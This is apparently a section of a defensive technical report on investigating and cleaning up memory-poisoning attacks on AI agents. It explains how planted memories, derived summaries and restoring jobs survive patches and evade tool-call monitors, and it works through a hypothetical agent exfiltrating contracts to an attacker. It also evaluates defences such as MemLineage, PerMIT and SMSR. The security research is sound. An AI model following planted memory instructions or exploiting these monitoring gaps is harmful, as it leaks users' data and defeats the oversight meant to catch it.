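Nobody has publicly identified the sender of the 10 February email either. They were right that an exposed npm token still worked, but their claim about the OpenVSX token conflicts with Rizwan's statement that Cline had replaced that token the day before. They may have stolen both tokens and tested only one, or been guessing. Cline could have checked both claims that day by trying the old tokens.

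## Why logs can look clean while the compromise survives

An event log records events such as a login, a change to a file or a call to one of the agent's tools. State is what exists now, including the entries in memory, the text of the system prompt and the tokens that still work. Responders can use logs to learn what happened, but they have to inspect the state to find out what the agent will load the next time it runs.

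Suppose an attacker planted a memory in March and the agent has loaded it every day since. In November's log, the agent starts, loads its memory and answers questions, as it did in October. The planted memory is still there, but the log contains no new suspicious event because nothing new has happened.

In the notation of Yang and colleagues, a log preserves some or all of the session records τ_t, while the state is the memory M_t. Because M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), a responder could in principle use the session records to work out what memory should contain now, but only if no record is missing, nothing except the memory system U writes to memory, and U gives the same result when rerun. The last condition often fails because many memory systems use a language model to summarise or merge entries. Opening the memory store and reading it is usually much easier.

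Inspecting state has weaknesses too. Responders can look in the wrong place, as when npm's token page showed Cline's team no active tokens while an exposed one still worked. Inspection also reveals little about past changes, such as an attacker editing a system prompt and later restoring it. Responders need to inspect state to find out whether a foothold remains, but they still need logs to learn how it got there and what it did.

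### Five gaps in a log

The logs may not go back far enough to include the attacker's write. A company may start logging only after it suspects a problem, or delete logs after a month to save space, much as Claude Code deletes old session transcripts. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, describes an attacker who plants an instruction in February that does its damage in April. A company that kept logs for 30 days would have a record of the damage, but would already have deleted the record of the instruction being planted.

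The log may record the write as an entry that looks normal. When MemGhost's emails got an agent to silently save a false memory, the agent wrote to its own memory under its normal account and with its normal permissions, so a search for failed logins or unfamiliar programs would miss it.

A log can also show that the agent read its memory but not which entry shaped the answer. ChatGPT copies saved memories into each new chat, so a "memory loaded" log entry would look the same before and after the SpAIware attack planted its instruction.

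Dormant memories leave even less evidence in the logs. The instruction that Das and colleagues planted did nothing until the user discussed a subject such as health or taxes, so the agent had no harmful action to log before then. *Zombie Agents* (2026), a study of planted instructions that keep renewing themselves in memory, likewise concludes that a compromised agent can still appear useful on normal tasks.

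Finally, an attacker may make the change outside the systems that the company logs. For example, a log of Lilli's conversations would not have shown an edit made to its prompts through the database. The database might have kept its own record, but a responder would have had to know to look there.

Asking the agent to explain its behaviour is a poor way to fill these gaps. Schneider warns that an agent may justify an action using what it has learned, including the planted memory. Its explanation could sound reasonable and still repeat the attacker's claim.

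### What a log of tool calls can reveal

In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tested whether a program could detect memory attacks from the agent's tool calls alone. The main attack, taken from Leong's earlier experiments, is a planted rule that makes the agent email the attacker in a later session. The detector receives the names, order and times of the tool calls in that later session. It doesn't receive the contents of memory, the user's messages or the email recipients.

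The simplest version of the detector flags a session if the agent recalled a stored fact before sending an email. If the attacker's address exists only in memory, and the agent can reach it only through a logged recall tool, the agent must use that tool before it can email the attacker.

This held in all 289 successful attacks that met these conditions, across four models, two ways of searching memory and two ways of sending data out. Leong acknowledges that the result is close to true by definition, so the count mainly confirms that the experiments worked as intended. The attacks came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and no single experiment covered enough of them to rule out exceptions in up to 10% of cases.

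The guarantee no longer holds when the program around the model loads memory automatically. The attacker's address then enters the agent's context without a tool call. HERMES, ChatGPT and Claude Code all load at least some of their memory this way, so a log of their tool calls would not show those reads.

Leong tested two arrangements of this kind. In one, the program supplied the attacker's rule directly, but the agent still had tools for saving and recalling facts. Of 40 successful attacks, 28 involved no recall. A second detection rule, which flags sessions with a save before a send, caught 24 of those 28, but it also flagged 22 of 33 harmless sessions. In the other arrangement, the agent had no memory tools and the program handled all memory. Neither rule caught any of the 53 successful attacks.

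The remaining 12 of the 40 attacks are arguably worse for an investigator. In those sessions, the agent recalled mostly harmless, unrelated facts before emailing the attacker. The detector would have flagged these sessions, but an investigator following the log would have examined the wrong entries. A log of tool calls shows that a recall came before an email, but not whether the email depended on it.

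### Why the detector failed on its own

Even when the recall is visible, the detector raises many false alarms, because harmless assistants also look things up before sending email. For example, an assistant might check who should receive a weekly report, then send it. In a test with 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions, including every one in which the agent recalled something before sending.

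Leong calculates that if 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the detector's alarms would be correct. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions, 100 of them attacks. The detector's simple rule caught 97.9% of successful attacks in Leong's main dataset, so it would catch about 98 of these. At the lowest false alarm rate, it would also flag about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless sessions. Someone would have to examine about 26 flagged sessions for each real attack it caught, even if every attack left a visible recall.

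In an earlier test, a more elaborate version of the detector, trained on 19 features of the tool calls, scored an AUROC of 0.99. But that test compared successful attacks with unsuccessful ones, all on agents whose memory already contained the attacker's rule. It included no ordinary sessions, which are nearly all of the sessions a real detector would process. The 2,520 sessions also produced only 22 distinct combinations of features, and a lookup table of those combinations scored as well as the trained model.

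An earlier version of the paper recommended using the detector as a first filter and then checking the email's recipient, but Leong has withdrawn this recommendation. In one test, the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses, and the two checks combined still flagged 45%. A company that rarely emails outsiders might get fewer false alarms, but most companies email customers and suppliers regularly.

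These results come from one researcher's simulated agents, and mostly from one kind of attack. Leong also built a version of MINJA, the attack that plants memories through ordinary queries. The retrieval of the planted record appeared in the log for all 80 successful attacks in which the agent had to use a tool to get it, and for none of the 141 in which the program supplied it. These attacks again came from too few distinct scenarios to count as independent confirmation. However, the main negative result hardly depends on the sample, because no detector can find an event that isn't in the log.

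A detector with other information may still succeed, for example by flagging an email sent to an address the company has never used, or by examining the text of the memories. Leong suggests that companies log the program's own retrievals as well as the agent's tool calls, and notes that OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, already defines separate records for them. This would reveal the missing reads but would not reduce the false alarms.

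### Finding the entry that shaped an answer

Even a complete list of the entries in the agent's context doesn't show which one caused a particular action. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a way to find out, called leave-one-out attribution. The investigator reruns the session once for each retrieved entry, with that entry removed, and checks whether the agent still takes the same action.

Twenty entries would require 20 reruns of a session that may have involved dozens of steps. An investigator would probably need several reruns per entry, because the same model can behave differently on the same input. The reruns also have to use simulated tools, or the agent might send the attacker another email.

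Leave-one-out attribution could miss a planted claim that appears in two entries, such as an original and its summary. Removing either entry leaves the claim in the other, so neither appears to matter. An investigator who suspects this would have to remove related entries together. For these reasons, the method seems better suited to checking a few important actions, such as a large payment, than to routine monitoring.

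### Attacks that look normal one step at a time

Some monitoring systems judge each step of an agent's work separately. In an article republished by Stuff, a technology site, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes working with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary to study delayed attacks. They examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, which are sequences of steps taken by agents with memory.

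The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The article doesn't define them, but presumably a backdoor trigger is a cue that activates a dormant instruction, and slow drift is a series of changes too small to look suspicious individually. Both could pass evaluations that covered only single steps, until their effects appeared in later interactions.

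*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker's text enters memory before the harmful action begins, so a check on a single turn cannot observe both. The agent may appear to save harmless text in one turn and make ordinary use of its memory in a later one.

The researchers also found that an agent could look riskier at one stage and less risky at the next before the attack succeeded. A security team that closes an alert once the agent's behaviour improves could therefore stop watching too early.

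The article gives no detection rates, model names or breakdown of the 2,614 trajectories by type of attack. It therefore supports the claim that step-by-step checks can miss delayed attacks, but not any estimate of how often they do. A few clear simulated examples would be enough to show that such misses can happen. Simulation can't show how common such attacks are outside the laboratory, or how a particular company's monitoring would perform, because the researchers chose both the attacks and the evaluations.

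They recommend testing agents over whole sequences of interactions. This should help with slow drift, which someone can see by comparing many steps. It helps less with a dormant memory if the sequence never includes the subject that activates it.

### How many clean sessions are enough

After an incident, a company may watch the agent for a while and conclude from its good behaviour that the problem is gone. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a planted memory would have had a chance to affect what the agent did during that time.

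Suppose a memory affects the agent whenever a certain subject comes up, which happens in 2% of sessions. If the sessions are independent, the probability that the subject never comes up in 50 sessions is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

Fifty clean sessions would therefore miss this memory more than a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it act at least once, the company needs n sessions, where

0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

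That means 149 sessions. The number rises quickly for rarer subjects, as the table shows.

| Chance that a session reveals the memory | Chance that 50 sessions miss it | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

The 95% is the chance that the sessions would reveal a planted memory if there were one. The chance that the agent is clean also depends on how likely a planted memory was to begin with. If a responder initially thought the odds were even, 50 clean sessions would reduce the probability of a planted memory to 0.36 / (1 + 0.36), or about 27%, and 149 would reduce it to about 5%.

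The calculation also assumes that the memory takes effect every time its subject comes up. If it takes effect only a quarter of the time, roughly the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna with most memory systems, a memory whose subject comes up in 2% of sessions will show in 0.5% of all sessions. The company then needs 598 sessions instead of 149.

Real sessions are unlikely to be independent either. If the memory concerns the monthly accounts, 50 sessions in the middle of the month could all fail to trigger it, and another 50 the following day would provide almost no further evidence. Someone also has to recognise the harmful session when it happens, and a recommendation that slightly favours one supplier could look normal.

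A responder can expose the memory much faster by deliberately raising its subject. If the memory triggers the harmful action in a quarter of sessions where its subject comes up, 11 such sessions give a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once. But the responder has to guess the subject, and the task has to allow the action, as Leong's follow-up test of GPT-5.4 showed.

*Remembering More, Risking More*, a study of how agents' safety changes as their memory grows, uses a method that responders could borrow. The researchers save a copy of the agent's memory and run a fixed set of test questions against it, with writes blocked so that the tests don't add entries to the memory being examined. They then compare the results with those of the same model without memory, which separates problems caused by memory from mistakes the model would have made anyway.

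Reading the memory store can reveal a planted entry even if no one has raised the subject it relates to. But the reader still has to recognise the entry, which is hard when a false account number looks like any other, or when a memory like ZombieAgent's may only point to instructions stored elsewhere. Tests can find some things that reading misses, and vice versa.

### What to record

Most companies can't fix these problems after an incident, because their logs never contained the information they need. The table lists three kinds of record that would help and the minimum each should contain.

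| When to record | What to keep | How a responder can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Each time anything changes memory | The old and new text, the document or message it came from, the session and the time | To trace a planted entry to its source and find other entries from the same source |
| Each session | The identifier and version of every entry in the agent's context, including those the program loaded by itself | To list the sessions that a planted entry could have affected |
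| Each session, and after each configuration change | A fingerprint of the system prompt, instruction files, hooks and other settings | To work out when a setting changed |

Schneider recommends recording the source, creation time, session and an initial trust score for every memory, even if the company doesn't yet use the information. He gives the example of an agent that summarises emails for several weeks without recording which email each summary came from. If the agent then starts misbehaving, it may be impossible to find the email responsible. He also recommends recording all memory operations in an audit log that nobody can alter.

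Leong's observability experiments show why logs should record the content of each write. The original logs recorded that the agent had saved something before emailing the attacker, but not what it had saved. To find out, Leong had to repeat the experiment with more detailed logging, which a company investigating a real attack usually can't do. In the repeat, the agent had saved the attacker's rule in all 37 of the successful attacks flagged as including a save.

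The list of loaded entries helps responders decide which past answers to check first. Suppose a responder finds a planted memory in a store that 5,000 sessions have used. If the records show that only 200 of those sessions loaded it, the responder can check those 200 first. The responder should also search for sessions that loaded memories derived from the planted one, so each summary should list the identifiers of the entries it came from.

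A configuration fingerprint shows that a file has changed, but not how or whether the change was malicious, so the company should also keep a copy of each version. For an assistant like Lilli, the fingerprint should cover the full prompt that the model receives. OpenClaw's agent is meant to edit SOUL.md, so frequent changes are normal, and a responder can use the fingerprints mainly to identify which versions to read.

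Fingerprints would also expose a change that keeps coming back. If someone cleaned SOUL.md after an attack like Zenity's and a scheduled task then rewrote it, the next fingerprint would match the attacker's version again. But a company that takes its first fingerprint after the attack will record the attacker's version as normal.

All these records should be kept where neither the agent nor the user's ordinary programs can change them, because otherwise a script like MemoryTrap's could forge them.

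### Privacy and storage costs

An assistant's memory may include details of a person's health, finances and family circumstances. Logging every write creates a second copy of this information, which security staff and contractors may be able to read. When a user deletes a memory, the company still holds the information unless it also deletes the log entry, which may be an investigator's only evidence of an attack.

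One option is to keep the text for a limited time, then retain only its fingerprint, source and date. The fingerprint would let a responder check whether a user's stored memory had contained a known planted entry. It would not match a reworded version, so it is much less useful for memory systems that rewrite their entries. Fingerprints of short, predictable facts also need to be made with a secret key, because otherwise someone could work out the text by fingerprinting likely candidates. The log should also store the values of environment variables as keyed fingerprints rather than plain text, because they may include passwords.

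Detailed logs also attract attackers. The npm worm of May 2026, for example, targeted Claude Code's session histories. If a log preserves planted text, that text could also influence another agent that a security team uses to analyse the log.

The log can stay small if the company avoids recording the same text repeatedly. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees who each start 20 sessions a day, and each session loads 20 memories of 500 bytes. Copying every loaded memory into the log would take 2 GB a day, or about 730 GB a year. Storing each version of a memory once and logging only a 16-byte identifier each time it loads would take 64 MB a day, or about 23 GB a year, plus the stored versions.

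Keeping the source documents takes more storage, because an agent may read long web pages and large attachments that contribute only a sentence to memory. A company could record only a web page's address, but the page's owner may change or remove it before anyone investigates. Saving only the passage that led to a memory write would take less space, but that passage may be hard to identify when a language model has summarised the whole page.

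## How to respond to and close an incident

Good records shorten an investigation, but responders still have to decide what to do first. In the eight-step sequence proposed here, they preserve the evidence, then stop anything that could undo the clean-up, and only then start cleaning up. An invented example shows why the order matters.

A firm uses an AI agent to handle its email. On day 40, the vendor patches a flaw that let hidden text in an email write to the agent's memory, and the firm installs the patch the same day. Nobody at the firm knows that an attacker used the flaw on day 3.

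### What the patch leaves behind

| Day | What happened | What remains after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | An email got the agent to save a rule: copy every signed contract to an outside archive, at an address the attacker controls | The rule still loads when the agent handles a contract |
| 10 | The agent summarised a long conversation and included the rule and the address | The summary can take the rule's place if someone deletes it |
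| 12 | The agent asked to email the address, and an employee approved | The agent can email the address without asking again |
| 17 | The firm set up a second agent for contract renewals and copied the rule into it | The second agent follows the rule too, and a nightly job copies contract rules between the agents if either lacks one |
| 29 | The agent sent the attacker an email thread that contained the password to the firm's document store | The password still works |
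| 31 | A monthly summary, based on the one from day 10, said that contracts go to the outside archive | The summary gives no address, but the agent can find it in the list of approved recipients or the original email |

If the firm only patches the flaw, other attackers can't use it, but the agent will keep sending contracts to this attacker. If an employee notices the rule on day 41 and deletes it, the nightly job will copy it back from the second agent.

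### 1. Isolate the agent and copy its state

The vendor's notice prompts the firm to investigate on day 41. A responder first cuts the agent off from the network, the mailbox and its other services so it can't send more contracts.

At this point, disconnecting the agent is better than shutting it down. Some evidence, such as the current conversation and certain environment variables, may exist only while the program is running. Ending a session can also alter evidence, because some agents write a summary to memory when a session closes. Here, that could add a third summary containing the attacker's rule.

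The responder then copies the memory store, its search index, instruction files, settings, scheduled tasks and logs. The copy preserves the evidence and lets the responder recreate the compromised agent for later tests. It also contains passwords and customer data, so the firm has to protect it as carefully as the original. Users of a hosted assistant may only be able to disconnect its services and export what the provider shows them, and need the provider's help to get the rest.

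### 2. List every place the agent loads state from

Without a list of places where an attacker could keep a foothold, a responder will probably clean only the ones they already know about. Besides the usual places, such as memory, instruction files and credentials, the list should include the documents the agent can search, the approvals it has received and any other agents that share its memory.

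If an agent turns completed tasks into reusable procedures, it is safer to rebuild an affected procedure than to delete only the step the attacker introduced. Dash and colleagues warn that some agents revise a procedure each time they use it and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. Later steps can come to depend on the attacker's step, so deleting it alone may not be enough.

In the example, the responder searches for the archive's address. This finds the rule, the first summary, the approval and the original email, but misses the monthly summary, which doesn't contain the address. A search for "archive" finds the monthly summary too. The list of scheduled jobs leads the responder to the second agent, whose log shows that it has also sent contracts to the attacker. The responder isolates and copies that agent as well.

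Habler, one of the researchers behind MemoryTrap, told Help Net Security that an agent that reads another's memory inherits any malicious content in it. He recommends checking data whenever it passes between agents. Such a check could have caught the rule on day 17, but only if it could detect that the archive didn't belong to the firm.

### 3. Stop whatever restores or reacts to changes

An attacker may have left something that undoes the clean-up, like the scheduled task in Zenity's attack on OpenClaw, or does damage in response to it, like the npm worm's token monitor. Responders have to disable any such mechanism before changing anything it monitors.

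Legitimate software can cause the same trouble. In the example, the responder pauses the nightly job because it would restore the rule. They also pause the deletion of old backups, because the firm keeps nightly snapshots of the agent's memory for 45 days and would otherwise delete the last clean one, from day 2, on day 47.

### 4. Revoke credentials and test that they fail

The responder reads everything the two agents sent to the archive and finds the document store's password in it. To avoid Cline's mistake, they confirm that the password works, change it, and confirm that the old one now fails. Changing a password doesn't always end open sessions or disable sharing links, so the responder checks those separately.

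They also replace the agents' own email credentials, because an attacker might have obtained them without leaving a trace in the sent mail. The document store's access log should show whether anyone used the stolen password.

An attacker can use stolen credentials even while the agent is offline. So if nothing on the machine reacts to revocation, a second responder can revoke them while the first responder is still working.

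### 5. Rebuild settings and prompts from known-good copies

Settings are cleaned before memory because a malicious hook left in the settings could undo the memory cleanup. Replacing a whole file with a known-good copy is safer than deleting suspicious lines, because the responder may not recognise every malicious line.

In the example, the system prompt and instruction files match the approved versions. The list of approved recipients contains the archive's address, which an employee added on day 12. The address is easy to overlook because the log correctly shows that an employee approved it. The responder restores the list from day 2 and asks staff to reapprove any later additions.

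Adding a warning to the system prompt is a poor alternative to removing what the attacker left. Leong gave nine open-weight models four security rules, including one against emailing any address the user had not provided in the current session. The attack still succeeded in 77.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models followed the planted instruction.

### 6. Clean the memory

Suppose the email agent had 600 memories at the end of day 2 and has added 15 a day since. By the end of day 40 it has 1,170. Three of them, the rule and the two summaries, are bad. The table compares three ways of removing them.

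| Method | What it loses | What it may miss | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | All 1,167 good memories | Copies in other agents, the original email and the approval | A complete list of memory stores |
| Restore the snapshot from day 2 | 567 good memories written since | Anything planted earlier, and copies in other agents | The date of the first bad write, and a snapshot the attacker couldn't change |
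| Remove selected entries and all derived memories | Three entries, including any useful facts in the two summaries | Reworded summaries, and other planted memories that nobody has found | The source of each entry, and which entries the agent used to write it |

Deleting all of an agent's memory makes sense when the memory has little value or the firm has no useful records. But it can also remove safeguards, such as a note that one client's contracts always need a lawyer's approval.

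Restoring a snapshot helps only if the responder chooses one from before the first bad write. A responder who mistook the summary from day 10 for the first bad write would restore the snapshot from day 9, which already contains the rule.

Selective removal preserves the most memory, but it works only if responders find every derived memory. Searching by the date of the attack would miss both summaries, and searching for the attacker's address would miss the monthly one.

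The firm could combine two of these methods by restoring the snapshot from day 2, then reviewing the 570 later memories and putting back the good ones. At one minute per memory, the review would take 9.5 hours. This combination seems the best choice here, although a tired reviewer could still readmit the harmless-looking monthly summary. With a hundred times as many entries, the review would be impractical.

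Whichever method the firm chooses, it also has to clean the second agent and both search indexes. It should move the original email to a place where neither agent can read it. In Leong's tests, one of the models that went back to the source document saved the instruction to memory again. The patch should stop the agent from saving the rule from hidden text again, but the agent might still follow the rule while reading the email.

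### 7. Test the cleaned agent

The best test is one that the compromised agent fails. The responder loads the preserved copy of the agent in an isolated environment with simulated email, gives it a signed contract and asks it to file the contract and notify the right people. Over 20 runs, the agent tries to email the archive six times. The copy dates from day 41 and includes the patch, so the result also confirms that the patch didn't end the compromise.

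The cleaned agent doesn't email the archive in any of 20 runs. If it still did so 30% of the time, and the runs were independent, the chance of this result would be

0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008.

This is strong evidence that the clean-up removed the rule's effect on this task. It provides little information about planted memories on other subjects. The responder has to test the second agent separately.

The test environment should include the documents the agent normally searches. Leong first tested 21 frontier models without a malicious document for them to find, and the reassuring results did not hold when the document was available. A firm could make a similar mistake by testing its agent with an empty mailbox, then reconnecting it to the real one.

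### 8. Watch the agent after reconnecting it

The firm restores the agent's access in stages. At first the agent can only read email, then it can draft replies for a person to approve, and finally it can send them itself. Alerts cover any message to the archive, any new memory that mentions the archive, and any unexpected change to the settings.

As with the clean-session calculation, the monitoring period should depend on how often the agent has a chance to misbehave. If it would have followed the rule for 30% of contracts, nine contracts give a 96% chance of seeing it do so at least once. Every scheduled job should also run at least once during this period. The next monthly summary is due on day 61, so a week of monitoring would end before it runs.

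### MemLineage: tracking what came from where

Selective removal would be much easier if the memory system recorded what the agent was reading when it wrote each entry. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a system that does this. Every entry has a digital signature from its writer, a trust level, and links to its parents, the entries that were in the model's context at the time. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. The trust level of a new entry c is

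trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ },

where w is the weight and τ is a threshold the operator sets. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for outside content, so a new entry inherits the level of its least trusted parent, ignoring any with weak links. The agent can still read an untrusted entry, but the system blocks sensitive actions, such as sending an email, that rely on it.

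Suppose the link from the attacker's email to the rule has a weight of 0.9, the link from the rule to the first summary 0.63, and the link from that summary to the monthly summary 0.44. With the threshold τ at 0.3, all three memories inherit the email's untrusted status. With τ at 0.5, the last link falls below the threshold, and the monthly summary becomes trusted because the system trusts any entry without a strong parent. Ouyang and Hou tested weights that decline at this rate and found that untrusted status reaches the end of a five-link chain only if the threshold is below about 0.22.

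One proof shows that untrusted status persists along a chain as long as every link stays above the threshold. It doesn't show that the system will record every link or weight it correctly, and it assumes that the attacker can't control the program around the model or steal a signing key.

In scripted tests of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. Each test was a single fixed sequence, so the results confirm that the mechanism works as designed but can't be used to estimate a success rate. In a live test, GPT-5.3-Codex summarised a malicious document in one session and used the summary in another. It took the harmful action in five of 20 runs without protection and in none of 20 with MemLineage.

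The attacks got through when a link was missing or had too low a weight, or when the chain was too long. Stricter settings closed these gaps, but one of those settings also blocked one of four legitimate workflows.

A responder could follow the links from a planted memory to everything derived from it, but Ouyang and Hou did not test this. They use "recovery" to mean repairing a blocked action, for example by replacing an attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill. A clean-up would depend heavily on the accuracy of the links. Their simplest method gives full weight to everything in the context, so a planted memory that loads in every session would be linked to nearly everything the agent wrote afterwards. Removing all of that would be little better than restoring an old snapshot.

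### PerMIT: approving exact values

A responder also needs to know which actions relied on untrusted memory. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would make this easier to determine. The model that plans and calls tools can't read untrusted memory directly. It receives a handle that refers to the content without revealing it, while a second model with no access to tools searches the memory.

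Before the planning model can read an untrusted value or use it in a sensitive action, a gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or a language model then approves or rejects it, and the system logs the decision.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design:

- **Actions.** Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the gate approved, character for character, for that tool.
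- **Reasoning.** If two runs differ only in their untrusted content, and everything displayed at the gate and every decision is the same, the agent behaves identically in both. The proof treats the model's random choices as the same in the two runs.

Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the core proofs for the single-user case. The proofs assume that the system labels sources correctly, that stored entries don't change, and that the gate displays values faithfully. They do not show that an approved value is safe or true.

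An approval covers a value and a tool, and the agent can reuse it for other tasks. In the example, once the employee had approved the archive's address for sending email, the agent could have reused that approval for every later contract. The log would show the responder exactly when that happened, but someone would still have to withdraw the approval.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT with four main models on Trojan Hippo, the benchmark by Das and colleagues. No attack succeeded when either the main model itself or a small Qwen model acted as the verifier, which decides what to approve. But at most 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate approved everything, so these tests show little about how well the verifiers recognise a malicious request. The verifiers also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests, depending on the main model and verifier. Jiang and colleagues have not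 tested attacks optimised against a live verifier.

The strictest defence in Trojan Hippo has a security proof, but its code had a flaw. A tool for searching email did not signal to the check on outgoing mail that the session had read untrusted content. With GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded on each of two memory designs. The logs don't establish that planted memories caused those emails, but they do show that a proof about a design does not protect against a mistake in the program.

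PerMIT also has a version for shared memory, which makes an entry available to everyone without further checks once enough different users have approved it. With a threshold of ten approvals, Jiang and colleagues calculate that a bad entry has less than a 0.9% chance of passing on each attempt. This assumes that honest reviewers catch at least 60% of bad entries and that the attacker controls only two identities. In their simulations, the risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes, as several agents running the same model might.

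### SMSR: limiting the effect of an entry nobody has found

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) aims to limit the damage while a bad entry is still in memory. It first signs every entry that arrives through the normal route and ignores any entry without a valid signature. This cut the success rate of attacks that wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. Signing would not have helped the firm, because the agent wrote the rule itself and the rule would have had a valid signature.

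The second part of SMSR covers such entries. It retrieves the 20 most relevant memories, picks five at random and generates an answer from them. It does this five times. A language model then labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 memories is bad, each group of five has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of including it. The probability that at least three of the five groups include it is

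Σ_{i=3}^{5} C(5, i) × 0.25^i × 0.75^(5−i) ≈ 0.104.

Sharma uses this as an upper bound on the attack's success, since a group without the bad memory should not produce the malicious answer. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. With a simpler consistency check modelled on the A-MemGuard defence, it succeeded only 3.8% of the time, but that check has no proven bound.

The guarantee weakens quickly as bad entries accumulate. With three bad entries among the 20, the same calculation gives a bound of 68.4%. The email agent has three bad entries, so the two derived summaries would remove most of the protection. In tests with a pool of 13 memories, three of them bad, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time.

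The bound also depends on how the system breaks ties. The proof assumes a malicious answer needs three of the five votes, but with three possible verdicts it can tie for first place with only two. The judge is a bigger concern, because each test question had a known correct answer and a known malicious one, whereas a judge at a real company might be unable to tell that an archive's address was false.

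SMSR makes ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma leaves memory passed between agents to future work, so the guarantee doesn't cover the second agent's copy.

Replacing the signing key could still help in a clean-up, because the system would then ignore every earlier memory, as if they had all been deleted. A responder could then use the new key to sign the entries they had checked. Sharma recommends changing the key every 30 to 90 days even without an incident, but few users would want their assistant to forget everything that often.

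### What existing guidance covers

The NIST guidance by Nelson and colleagues supports the general order of this response. It separates containment, eradication and recovery, and recommends looking for persistence on other potential targets and checking backups before using them. It leaves out detailed technical procedures, so it doesn't help responders decide what to do with a summary of a deleted memory or an approval that an employee gave after being misled.

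Advice specific to AI agents is more useful for deciding where to look. A responder who followed OWASP's broad reading of memory poisoning would check hooks and configuration files as well as the memory store. MITRE's OpenClaw study offered defences for poisoned memory but none yet for configuration changes. Habler's advice in Help Net Security doesn't cover how to find derived copies or when an agent can go back into service.

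Product guides can be more specific, but they can also omit an important foothold. OpenClaw's guide, for example, omits SOUL.md. For now, a firm that relies on agents should write its own procedure for handling derived memories, shared memory and reconnection before it has an incident.

### When to declare the incident closed

The three conditions that follow from containment, eradication and recovery are easier to apply when each requires specific evidence. The table lists eight proposed criteria.

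| Criterion | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The entry vector is closed | The attacker's original email no longer creates a memory when a patched test agent reads it |
| Responders have compared all persistent state with a known-good copy or rebuilt it | A completed list for both agents, including the approved recipients |
| Nothing restores the attacker's changes | Settings and memory stay clean after the nightly job and the monthly summary have run |
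| Stolen credentials no longer work | The document store's old password worked before the change and failed after it, and no old sessions or links remain |
| Planted and derived memories are gone | Searches of both agents' memory and search indexes find no trace of the rule, and the firm has marked every snapshot from day 3 onwards as unsafe to restore |
| The cleaned agents pass a test that the compromised ones failed | Neither agent emails the archive in 20 runs of the contract task |
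| Someone has accounted for the agents' actions | A list of every contract sent to the attacker, with a decision on whom to notify |
| Monitoring has lasted long enough | Each agent has handled at least nine contracts since reconnection, and day 61 has passed |

Some of this evidence may not exist. For example, if the firm had kept snapshots for only 30 days, it would have no clean one to restore. It should then use a method that needs fewer records, in this case probably deleting both agents' memories entirely. It shouldn't treat a criterion as met just because nobody can check it.

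A named person should approve the closure and record any remaining risk the firm has accepted. The firm can't get the contracts back, but it can close the incident once it has told the affected customers and dealt with any other consequences. It should keep the alert for the archive's address afterwards, and reopen the incident if the address reappears in either agent's memory or outgoing mail.
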